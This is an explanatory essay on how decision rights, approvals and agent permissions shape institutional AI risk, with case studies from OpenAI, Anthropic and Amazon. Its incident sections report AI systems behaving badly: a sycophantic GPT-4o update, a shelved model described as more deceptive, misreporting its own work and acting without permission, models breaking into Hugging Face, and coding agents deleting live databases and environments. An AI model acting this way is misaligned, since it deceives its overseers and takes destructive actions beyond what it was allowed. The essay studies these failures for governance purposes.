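# Decision Rights and Authority Structures as Sources of Institutional AI Risk

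## What decision rights are and what is claimed about them

Institutional AI risk is the risk that an organisation's own rules, incentives and lines of authority lead an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do harm, or allow harm to continue. Much of the writing about it concerns decision rights. A decision right is the recognised power to make a particular decision and have others act on it, such as the decision to put a system into use or switch it off. An organisational explanation traces harm from an AI system to how an organisation assigned authority, information and incentives, rather than to a fault in the model, which is the more obvious explanation. Both explanations can be true of the same incident, and most of the argument is over how much weight each deserves.

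Take an invented insurer that covers homes against water damage. It buys a claims model from a software company. The software company is the developer, the organisation that builds a model or AI system, and the insurer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use in its own work. The model reads each claim and proposes to pay or refuse. The insurer also connects it to the payment system and the outgoing mail, which makes it an AI agent: an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts as well as producing text or scores. In its first winter the system refuses several hundred burst-pipe claims that the policy covers. People at the insurer had these decisions to make, roughly in this order:

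1. Whether to approve the system for use at all, and for which claims.
2. What permissions to give it: which accounts it can reach, how large a payment it can release, whether it can send a refusal letter.
3. Whether to accept what it proposes. The person assigned to check its outputs or actions is the reviewer, and a reviewer's decision to reject or change a proposal is an override.
4. Whether to pass on a warning. A complaints clerk who sees refusals piling up can take the matter to someone with the authority to act on it, which is escalation.
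5. Whether to stop it. The decision right to suspend or withdraw a system in use is stop authority.
6. Who answers for the harm, to the customers, the regulator or a court.

People can get any of these wrong while the model stays exactly as it is.

### Formal and real authority

Economists developed most of the vocabulary long before AI agents existed. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as the right to decide on an action and take it. They tie this right to power, meaning that the decision will take effect. For this reason, the definition above includes the word "recognised". If colleagues ignore a manager's order to switch the model off, she has little right to switch it off. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) applies this theory to AI, and treats the authority an organisation gives an AI system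 as something to raise or lower as the evidence about the system changes.

A person can hold the right to make a decision without controlling the outcome. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Formal authority comes from a rule, a contract or a job description. In their example, a company's shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose because the divisions know more. At the insurer, the head of claims has the formal authority and signs every refusal, in a batch of nine hundred on a Friday afternoon. An engineer at the software company chose the score below which a claim fails, so he has most of the real authority, though he may not know it.

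Software can entrench the gap between formal authority and how decisions are actually made. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a consumer-goods company sets up an AI agent to pre-approve discounts and configures its permissions from the official map of roles. The agent correctly blocks a new regional director. But it has no way to register that the company really relies on someone with no formal authority in the system for these decisions, so it complies with documented policy without reflecting how the company decides.

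### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Accountability is a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify his conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a parliament, an auditor or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about European public bodies.

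Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability must include consequences, and some would stop at the questioning and the judgement. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of them, whether or not anyone ever imposes them, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The consequences needn't be formal. An ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still get redress, and bad publicity may end an official's career. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* sets out the same sequence of explanation, debate and consequences, and counts rewards among the consequences, as Bovens does.

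Assigned responsibility is weaker than accountability. Suppose the insurer keeps a register of AI systems with a column headed "owner", and the head of claims is named in it. That gives her a task, but she is accountable in Bovens's sense only if somebody can call her in, ask why nobody noticed the burst pipes, and act on a bad answer. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Who Can Say No?*, arguing that a written record of who decided makes people answerable, but that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing.

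Legal liability is a separate concept, meaning a duty in law to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. Bovens counts courts among his forums, so a trial can produce accountability. A court can also hold the organisation liable as a single body, and Bovens observes that it then doesn't have to work out which official did what, a difficulty he calls the problem of many hands. The insurer could settle with every customer it wrongly refused and never find out who chose the payment rules. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) calls the AI version of this problem "accountability failure", which covers incidents that nobody can attribute to a responsible unit, a contractual owner or an audit trail.

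Accountability mostly concerns past actions, though people who expect to be questioned tend to behave differently beforehand. Control is broader and includes orders and rules issued in advance. A person or company can therefore have control and escape accountability. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) uses the phrase "authority without consequence" for a model provider that has final say over a customer's actions but doesn't bear the full results. In principle, someone can also be held accountable without having control, such as a reviewer who is blamed for nine hundred refusals she had no time to read.

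### Separating proposal from approval

One person could hold several of these rights at once. The classic argument about which ones to keep apart is Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), which divides a decision into four steps. Initiation is making a proposal, as when the head of claims asks for the model. Ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead, which a risk committee does at the insurer. Implementation is carrying out the decision, as when her staff connect the model to the payment system. Monitoring is measuring how the people who decided have performed and rewarding them accordingly. At the insurer, an internal auditor counts the wrongful refusals, and the count affects her bonus.

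Initiation and implementation usually go to the same people, and Fama and Jensen call the pair decision management. They call ratification and monitoring decision control. They argue that organisations separate management from control wherever the people who run important decisions don't bear a major share of the financial effects. The head of claims gets the credit for lower staff costs this year, but the owners pay for the lawsuits in three years' time. If she also approves her own proposal and grades her own results, little stops her from favouring herself at their expense. Auditors apply the same rule to cash, recommending that an employee who handles billing take no part in receiving or recording customers' payments.

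Small firms are an exception when one or two people have all the relevant knowledge and also own the business. They bear their own losses, so splitting the steps would cost more than it saves. In a large organisation the knowledge is scattered, and splitting the steps lets the people who know the work make the proposals while others keep a check on them.

The argument must be extended to cover AI harm. Fama and Jensen reason from which forms of organisation survive, and the separation protects people with a claim on the profits, which a customer with a flooded kitchen does not have. The shareholders may even gain from the refusal for a while. So a separate approver protects customers only if the approver's job includes looking after their interests, which the theory alone does not guarantee.

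### Three ways authority can be unclear

Authority can be unclear because nobody holds the right to decide. At the insurer, the purchase contract covers the fee and the start date, the IT department keeps the servers running, and the claims department uses the output. When refusals climb in December, everyone the complaints clerk asks can recommend a pause but not order one. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners fear this problem with AI agents, which might go on "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to shut them down.

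In another insurer, several people believe they hold the right. The head of claims suspends automatic refusals on Monday. On Tuesday the operations director, who has a target for clearing claims within five days, turns them back on. Each can cite a document in support. A less visible failure occurs when the head of claims and the risk officer each assume the other is monitoring the refusal rate, so neither does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that divided responsibility can support effective checks when roles and powers to intervene are clear, but becomes a vulnerability when gaps between roles mean that nobody properly assesses or controls something consequential.

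The case that looks best on paper is one where someone holds a decision right but can't use it. The insurer's risk officer has written authority to stop the system, but he doesn't see the complaint figures, which go to customer service. Even if he did, he couldn't stop the system immediately, because the developer controls the switch and the contract requires thirty days' notice.

Jensen and Meckling explain why the missing information is hard to supply. Some knowledge, which they call specific knowledge, is hard to transfer from one person to another, so an organisation has to move the knowledge to whoever has the decision right, or move the right to whoever has the knowledge. Forwarding everything to the risk officer would not solve this, because to pick out the one line about frozen pipes in December, somebody would have had to know already that it was the line that mattered, which became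 obvious only later.

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control exists when someone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control exists when identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use those technical means. The risk officer has the authority but little of the information, independence or time.

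These situations need different fixes. Appointing an owner helps when there is none, but it makes matters worse when two people already think they are the owner, and it does not help when a risk officer already has the title.

### What people claim, and how strongly

The claim about authority contrasts it with model quality, which is how accurately and reliably a model does its task in the conditions of use, including whether it stays within what it was authorised to do. The conditions matter because a model that scored well on summer insurance claims may do badly on claims for frozen pipes. Telling a failure of authority from a failure of model quality takes investigation. An insurer's model might wrongly refuse a claim because it misread the policy, or because it correctly read last year's policy, which nobody had the job of replacing. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for a governance layer in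 company AI, says that people often misclassify governance failures as model issues for this reason.

The weakest version of the claim is that unclear authority contributes to harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes roughly this claim. It argues that weak permissions, inadequate evaluation and incentives to deploy can make other failures possible, and that an analyst should trace those connections rather than attribute the outcome solely to a model or an operator. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help a manager decide how much to spend on clarifying authority.

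A stronger claim is that the same model does more harm under worse authority. Evidence for this claim has to hold the model constant. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) warns that well-resourced organisations may both govern better and deploy better models. In that case, a well-run insurer would have fewer wrongful refusals, but its governance might have contributed nothing to that result. Conversely, difficult or failing decisions may attract more governance, which would make effective arrangements appear to go with bad results.

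The strongest claim is that most AI harm comes from authority structures rather than from the model. This doesn't follow from comparing organisations that run the same model. Suppose two insurers use an identical model on similar claims. The insurer with clear authority wrongly refuses 400 customers before someone stops the system, and the insurer with muddled authority wrongly refuses 600. Muddled authority accounts for the extra 200 refusals, but 400 customers were wrongly refused even where authority was clear, and most observers would attribute those refusals to the model. Defending the strongest claim would require counting harms across many organisations, with a rule for classifying those that have both causes.

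A similar claim is nonetheless common, mostly among people who advise organisations. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, wrote in a review of incidents that the biggest AI failures of 2025 "weren't technical. They were organizational". The Digital Economist's *AI's Next Failure*, a paper for executives, predicts that the next major failure in most enterprises is less likely to come from an imperfect model than from leaders letting AI spread faster than they can govern it. It adds that without clear decision rights, AI risk becomes "everyone's concern and no one's responsibility". A commentary in Fortune says that when AI programmes disappoint, the issue is "rarely the technology itself", and puts decision rights first among the breakdowns. *Responsible AI is now a governance risk, not an ethics debate*, published in the university publication Monash Lens,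 blames many failures on unclear responsibility, weak oversight and authority spread across too many parties.

Few of these statements make the strongest claim. Fortune's commentary is about wasted investment more than harm. The Digital Economist offers a forecast. Monash Lens writes of "many" failures and denies only that "technical flaws alone" explain them. ISACA's category of "organizational" failure includes weak controls and misplaced trust as well as unclear ownership. Its first example is a hiring platform used by McDonald's, where researchers got into an administrator account with the password 123456 and could view data linked to 64 million job application records. Whether this organisational failing was also a failure of decision rights depends on whether anyone had the authority to fix the account, which ISACA does not make clear.

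Several of those making these claims also have something to sell. ISACA offers a credential in AI risk, and its *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals* advertises the accompanying review course, question database and manual. Compare the Cloud's *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk credential as oversight lags AI adoption* reports that ISACA launched the credential alongside its own research, which suggested that most European organisations had rolled out AI without the governance to manage it. One of the Digital Economist paper's two authors leads a risk-consulting practice at Deloitte, and the other founded a consultancy that designs governance systems.

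The consulting firm McKinsey makes a milder claim. In its *Trust in the age of agents*, partner Rich Isenberg calls agency "a transfer of decision rights" and says that the question shifts from whether the model is accurate to who is accountable when it acts. The firm has a stake in that shift because, according to its *Accountability by design in the agentic organization*, it has spent decades helping to design organisational structures.

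Academic writers have less money at stake, though governance scholars gain readers when a problem is attributed to governance. Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work at universities, argue that "control is not taken by AI but given away" and propose governance measures. Wang works at a company, Ond Holdings, and his paper recommends a scheme for approving and recording AI actions.

None of this makes the claim false. Consultants and auditors know such failures at first hand because organisations call them in after a breakdown. For the same reason, they may see few organisations that have not broken down.

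## Approving an AI system for use

An approval settles whether an organisation uses an AI system, for what work, and on what evidence. At the insurer, the head of claims proposes the system, since her department will use the model and pay for it from her budget. She also collects the evidence, most of which comes at first from the developer, which wants the sale. A careful insurer would ask for a trial on its own past claims, including winter ones, and have someone outside her department assess the results. It would also write down the limits of the approval, such as water damage below a certain sum. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* warns that permission for a limited use can silently become authority for a wider one, and nobody will notice the change unless the limit was recorded.

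Other people can then object, but their objections do not always block approval. The IT department can usually block insecure software. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw based on conversations with managers and lawyers, reports that people often treat "IT says it's fine" as approval of the whole system. IT staff have checked whether the software is secure, compatible and stable, but nobody asked them whether it refuses the right claims. The columnist also kept hearing "We have a committee", and found that such committees discuss and recommend without being accountable for the result.

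A request to use an AI system may also go unanswered. The insurer's risk committee meets once a quarter, and it might run out of time and postpone its decision on a model until March. The department must wait if the model needs approval before use, but if it may go ahead unless someone objects within ten days, the model goes live without anyone having read the file.

### When nobody can approve, and when anybody can

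Some organisations have no one with the authority to approve an AI system. Vaughan (2026), in *AI Isn't the Problem. Decision Rights Are*, describes this in membership associations, where decisions about AI are too operational for the board, too consequential for staff to take alone and too urgent for committees. While the association puts off deciding, staff adopt tools informally, without supervision or shared learning. Vaughan is a consultant and gives no figures on how often this happens, but it is easy to see how it could. A busy claims handler, for example, might paste a surveyor's report into a chatbot on her own phone because she has nobody to ask for permission.

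In other organisations, any team can launch an AI system, so a bad system will be used if even one team accepts it. For example, an insurer's home insurance team might try a claims model and reject it, and a month later the holiday-lets team might buy it without having heard about the trial.

A ban on AI systems that nobody has the authority to lift tends to turn into a policy as loose as letting any team launch one, because each employee is left to decide alone. A firm where any team can launch a system at least has purchase orders, so somebody can later find out which systems are running.

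### How many people should have to agree

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) gave economists a way to compare approval structures by how reviewers' errors combine. It assumes that everyone who judges projects sometimes rejects good ones and accepts bad ones. In a hierarchy, a second bureau reviews only the projects that the first accepts, so both must approve. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects goes to another, so approval from either is enough. The same arithmetic applies to two people reviewing an AI system, although the paper is about whole economies and considers profit rather than safety.

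Suppose two reviewers judge a system independently, and each accepts it with probability *p*. If both must accept it, the system is approved with probability *p*². If one acceptance is enough, the system is rejected only when both reviewers reject it, so it is approved with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². Now suppose each reviewer accepts 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones.

| Rule | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved |
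|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 30% |
| Both must accept | 81% | 9% |
| Either may accept | 99% | 51% |
| Both must accept, but the second copies the first | 90% | 30% |

With five teams that can each launch, and the same 30% error rate, an unsafe system finds a taker 83% of the time.

The better rule depends on the stakes. The two rules give different answers only when the reviewers disagree, which happens with 18% of safe systems and 42% of unsafe ones. If 80 of every 100 proposed systems are safe, letting either reviewer accept a system approves about 14 more safe systems and 8 more unsafe ones than requiring both to accept it. Requiring both is therefore better if an unsafe system does more than about 1.7 times as much damage as a safe one does good. That is probably true of a model that refuses burst-pipe claims, but not of one that suggests meeting times.

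The last row of the table shows two approvals that provide no more protection than one. If the second reviewer trusts the first and signs whatever arrives, the share of unsafe systems approved rises from 9% back to 30%. If she copies the first reviewer's decision half the time and checks properly the other half, the share is about 20%. Two diligent reviewers can fail in much the same way when both rely on one test report, because they both miss any problem missing from it.

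Reviewers may also change their standards when they know someone else will check. In the discussion paper that preceded the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) show that reviewers in a hierarchy set a lower bar than reviewers in a polyarchy. This makes sense in the model because two very strict checks in a row would reject too many good projects. It doesn't make sense when the second check is a formality, because the first reviewer has then lowered the bar for no reason. Even with two real checks, if each reviewer came to accept 55% of unsafe systems, requiring both approvals would let through about 30% of them, the same as one careful reviewer alone.

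This adjustment can reverse the ranking of the two rules. With fixed standards, a poorer batch of proposals favours requiring both approvals. But Sah and Stiglitz also analyse a case where reviewers choose their own standards and a bad project loses exactly what a good one earns. The polyarchy then does better whenever good projects make up less than half the batch, because all reviewers have become stricter and a second reviewer can accept good projects that the first rejected. This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal gains and losses, which is hard to defend for a system that could do serious harm.

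Sah and Stiglitz also consider rules under which a project goes ahead unless someone vetoes it. With two reviewers, letting a project go ahead unless both object gives the same results as letting either one accept it, if coordination takes no time or resources. This holds only if every reviewer answers, though, and the insurer's committee had run out of time.

### What reaches the person who signs

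In Sah and Stiglitz's model of a hierarchy, the first bureau tells the second only yes or no. They treat this as an extreme case, but argue that people can neither pass on everything they observed nor fully put their judgement into words. In real approvals, people send more than a yes or no up the organisation, but the problem is which information gets through.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* proposes a theory of "qualification attrition", in which the assumptions, doubts and conditions attached to a finding weaken as people or AI systems summarise it for the next reader. In the paper's example, an analyst finds with moderate confidence that an option is best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. The executive receives only the statement that the analysis identifies the option as optimal.

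The insurer's tester might write that the model agreed with human assessors on 96% of claims from April to September, that the sample contained no claims for frozen pipes, and that somebody should test it again before winter. The head of claims might then put "96% agreement in a six-month trial" on a slide, and the secretary of the risk committee, who has eleven items to fit on two pages, might write "validated". Each would have fairly summarized what they had in front of them, but the committee would approve the model for use in winter even though nobody had tested it on winter claims.

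The paper calls the result the formation–authorisation gap, the difference between what the signer would need to know and what she can see, understand and question. Asking for more documentation may not narrow the gap, because length is not its cause. A one-page summary can include the condition about winter even when a two-hundred-page report buries it.

All of this is theoretical, since the paper draws together earlier research and does not measure any organisation. The paper acknowledges that the gap would add little if it were just another name for poor analysis. Its stronger prediction is that a wider gap makes a badly supported decision more likely even when the analysis is equally good. Someone could test this by following a set of approvals from first draft to signature and recording which conditions remain. The process is older than AI, but AI systems can produce finished-looking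 summaries faster and in greater numbers.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI has published a detailed account of an approval it regrets. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to training. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

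Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. Automated tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and the small number of users OpenAI had given the update to seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model to get a feel for it, reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None of the expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

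OpenAI launched the model because its quantitative results were good, even though some expert testers were uneasy. It writes that "we decided to launch" without naming a person or committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision-maker had talked to the testers or had only read a line about tone in a summary.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It then made behavioural problems, including those of hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, formal reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". (An A/B test compares how users respond to two versions.) Previously, favourable metrics could outweigh testers' concerns. The new rule brings testers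 closer to being a second reviewer who must approve a launch. By the arithmetic above, that should stop more bad updates but also delay some good ones because a tester disliked the model's manner.

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported the company's confirmation. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief Saachi Jain said that the model had fallen short in tests of whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. This was a step backwards, since OpenAI's *Safety overview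 GPT-6 Astra* had described the previous Astra model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

The new model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to ease off when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that in safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

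The two cases do not prove that the 2025 rule worked. The hard part of that rule is the promise to stop a launch when the test results are good and only the experts are uneasy. GPT-6.1 Astra's results were bad. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. A release would also have been awkward to defend at the time, whatever the rule, because OpenAI's models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, and the company had said only days before the announcement that it would halt some training of its top models.

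The decision also concerned release to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different controls. Jain told the Journal that the bar is particularly high when a model is released to users. Shelving a release therefore does not determine whether the company's own staff may use the model.

### Who decides at the laboratories

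OpenAI has written down who makes decisions about the most severe risks. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group may recommend approving deployment, testing further or strengthening the protections. A model that reaches the framework's "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

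Fama and Jensen would notice that the executives who approve the safeguards also run the business that earns money from the release. The advisory group can warn them but cannot refuse approval. That leaves the board as the separate check, and OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. These details may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new framework was on its way. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has also brought in outside organisations to evaluate its models and safeguards.

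Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the approval decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. This is a weaker check than requiring the board's consent. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the 2024 version may not describe its current arrangements.

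In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and its largest investor, Microsoft, were able to defeat a decision that the board had the formal authority to make. The directors, who sat on the board of the non-profit organisation that controlled the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were off the board. A law firm that later reviewed the events concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion.

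The same review found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, so the board was not trying to stop a model. The episode still matters for releases because a committee that delays a launch needs the same employees and investors to accept the delay. The committee also needs to know about the launch in advance, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

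### The cost of another approval

People who build useful systems object that every extra approval slows them down, and extra approvals do have a downside. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh the gains from more evaluation against its expense, including the working hours that committees use. With the reviewers in the table, a second required approval blocks another 21 of every 100 unsafe systems, but also another 9 of every 100 safe ones. A third blocks about 6 more unsafe systems and 8 more safe ones, and a fourth blocks 2 more unsafe systems and 7 more safe ones. These figures assume that every reviewer really checks, which becomes less likely as more signatures are required.

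Slow approval can also cause the unsupervised use it is meant to prevent. If an insurer takes until March to approve an AI tool, a claims handler with sixty files will use one on her phone in December. This is the best argument for fewer approvals, and it applies mainly to cheap tools that anyone can get. It is weaker for a model that needs a contract and a connection to the payment system, since no employee can set that up alone.

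A second real check makes most sense where the harm would be large or hard to undo. For other decisions, Vaughan recommends naming one person who can decide, within a stated area and for a limited time, and who must report what the organisation learned. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* similarly suggests that if the person who signs can't get an adequate account of the evidence, she may do better to reduce the commitment than to ask for more documents. The insurer's committee could have approved the model for two hundred claims, with every refusal going to a human assessor, and reviewed it in January, when the sample would have included some claims for frozen pipes.

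## Giving an AI agent permission to act

An approved AI agent cannot act until somebody connects it to other systems, usually through an account. The insurer's claims agent has to log in to the payment system and the mail server, where it can do whatever its account allows. A company can create a new account for an agent, but it is quicker to run the agent under the account of whoever set it up.

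Suppose the insurer's engineer does that. Three years ago, an administrator gave her account the right to delete claim files so that she could clear out duplicates, and nobody took it away. The agent now has that right too. No one decided that an AI system should be able to delete claim files, and the risk committee doesn't know that this one can.

The engineer was less dangerous than the agent with the same access, partly because she works among other people. If she mentions that she is about to delete two thousand files, a colleague may ask whether the lawyers still need them. An agent can go from plan to deletion in seconds, and no colleague hears about it beforehand unless somebody has set the agent up to stop and ask.

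Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task requires, so the agent could read claims and propose payments but not delete a file. Two-person approval requires someone other than the proposer to agree before an action happens, as when a bank requires two signatures on a large transfer. An action is reversible if somebody can undo it with reasonable effort and expense before it does much harm. Putting a claim on hold is reversible, but sending a refusal letter is not, because the customer may give up on the claim as soon as she reads it.

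Whether someone can undo an action often depends on luck or preparation. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes what happened when Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which systems were real and erased the live site along with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from his cloud provider. He wrote afterwards that by letting the agent both make and execute the changes, he had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

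### The December 2025 outage at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times linked it to Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon uses internally and sells by subscription. Amazon blamed the outage on access controls.

Four unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. (An environment is the servers, settings and data that a piece of software runs on.) The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.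 Gizmodo adds that the engineer had broader permissions than lower-ranking employees. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper of at least two outages in which engineers had let an agent fix a problem without intervening, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Its published statement said that the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The service, AWS Cost Explorer, helps customers track their cloud spending. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon also said that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said that the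 engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

Both sides agree that there was an outage, that an AI tool was involved, and that the engineer's permissions were too broad. They also agree that AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. They disagree about whether the AI tool was a cause, about how serious the outage was (Amazon calls it "brief"), and about the second outage, which Amazon says never affected AWS.

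Amazon's statement does not mention whether Kiro deleted the environment or whether the engineer had turned off its requests for authorisation. Knowing the second would help locate the failure. If Kiro asked and the engineer agreed without thinking, the review failed. If the engineer had turned the requests off, he gave the agent too much freedom. If Kiro went ahead despite a setting that required it to ask, the product was at fault, as with other agents that exceed clear instructions.

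### The reported rule on senior sign-off

Amazon had more outages in March 2026, this time on its shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times then reported an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the email said junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

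Amazon denies that such a rule exists. A spokesperson told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that these engineers do not need senior sign-off, and Amazon publicly said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. There is other evidence that the company tightened its controls. Roytburg cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 important systems. Amazon's denial could be true even if the two-review rule exists, because that rule depends on which system an engineer is changing, not on whether he used AI.

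The part AI played in these outages is also in dispute. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company nevertheless describes the cause as "unrelated to AI" and says its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have.

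"Unrelated" is hard to defend when an AI tool gave the bad advice. Amazon has a point about the outdated wiki page. Somebody should have updated it, and a new employee who read it might have made the same mistake. But the page was a second cause, alongside the AI tool's advice.

The reported rule would have been poorly suited to the outages that preceded it. A reviewer looking for AI-written code would have missed the wiki incident, because the AI tool only gave advice. The rule would not have covered the December change either if the engineer was senior, as his broad permissions suggest he may have been.

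### Would any tool have done the same?

Amazon calls the December outage a coincidence, arguing that the same thing "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is true but incomplete. Anyone or anything using a role that allows deletion can delete, which is a good reason to fix the role regardless of who or what uses it.

But the chance of an outage also depends on how often a user of the role tries to delete something. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if a person wrote it to do so. An engineer using one would have had to choose the deletion himself, but according to the Financial Times, Kiro selected it. Engineers do rebuild environments from scratch, especially test environments that no customer depends on, and a tired engineer might do it to a live one, though many would hesitate. Nobody outside Amazon can tell what this engineer would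 have done.

Suppose a person with this role would try to delete a live environment in one repair out of 1,000, and an agent in one out of 100. Either could cause the outage, as Amazon says, but the agent would cause ten times as many over the same number of repairs. To establish that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need to show that the two rates are about equal. The Decoder reports that the company had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gives no figures. Amazon is well placed to produce them by comparing destructive mistakes per thousand changes made with and without agents under the same permissions. Even if the rates were equal, there would be more outages if agents made more changes.

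"User error" is also a poor description of a misconfigured role, because the engineer who used the role may not have configured it. If Amazon made peer review mandatory only after the outage, the lack of review was a gap in the company's rules rather than one engineer's mistake.

This explanation suits Amazon, which both develops and deploys Kiro, because it admits a slip in the company's access controls but clears a product the company sells. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had also set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool, and that goal would look worse if the tool had misjudged a repair. These interests don't show that Amazon is wrong. The newspaper's sources may have had motives too, since employees under pressure to use a tool can be quick to blame it.

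Here an organisational explanation protects the product, although such explanations are usually the less comfortable ones for the company involved. Any developer can use the same defence, because an agent can hardly do damage without some permission that the customer might have withheld. The defence is fair when the customer gave the agent far more access than its job required. It is much weaker when the job required the access and the agent used it badly, or when the developer had advertised the agent as safe to run unsupervised. The argument is more complicated still when an outside contractor runs the agent.

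### When an action needs approval

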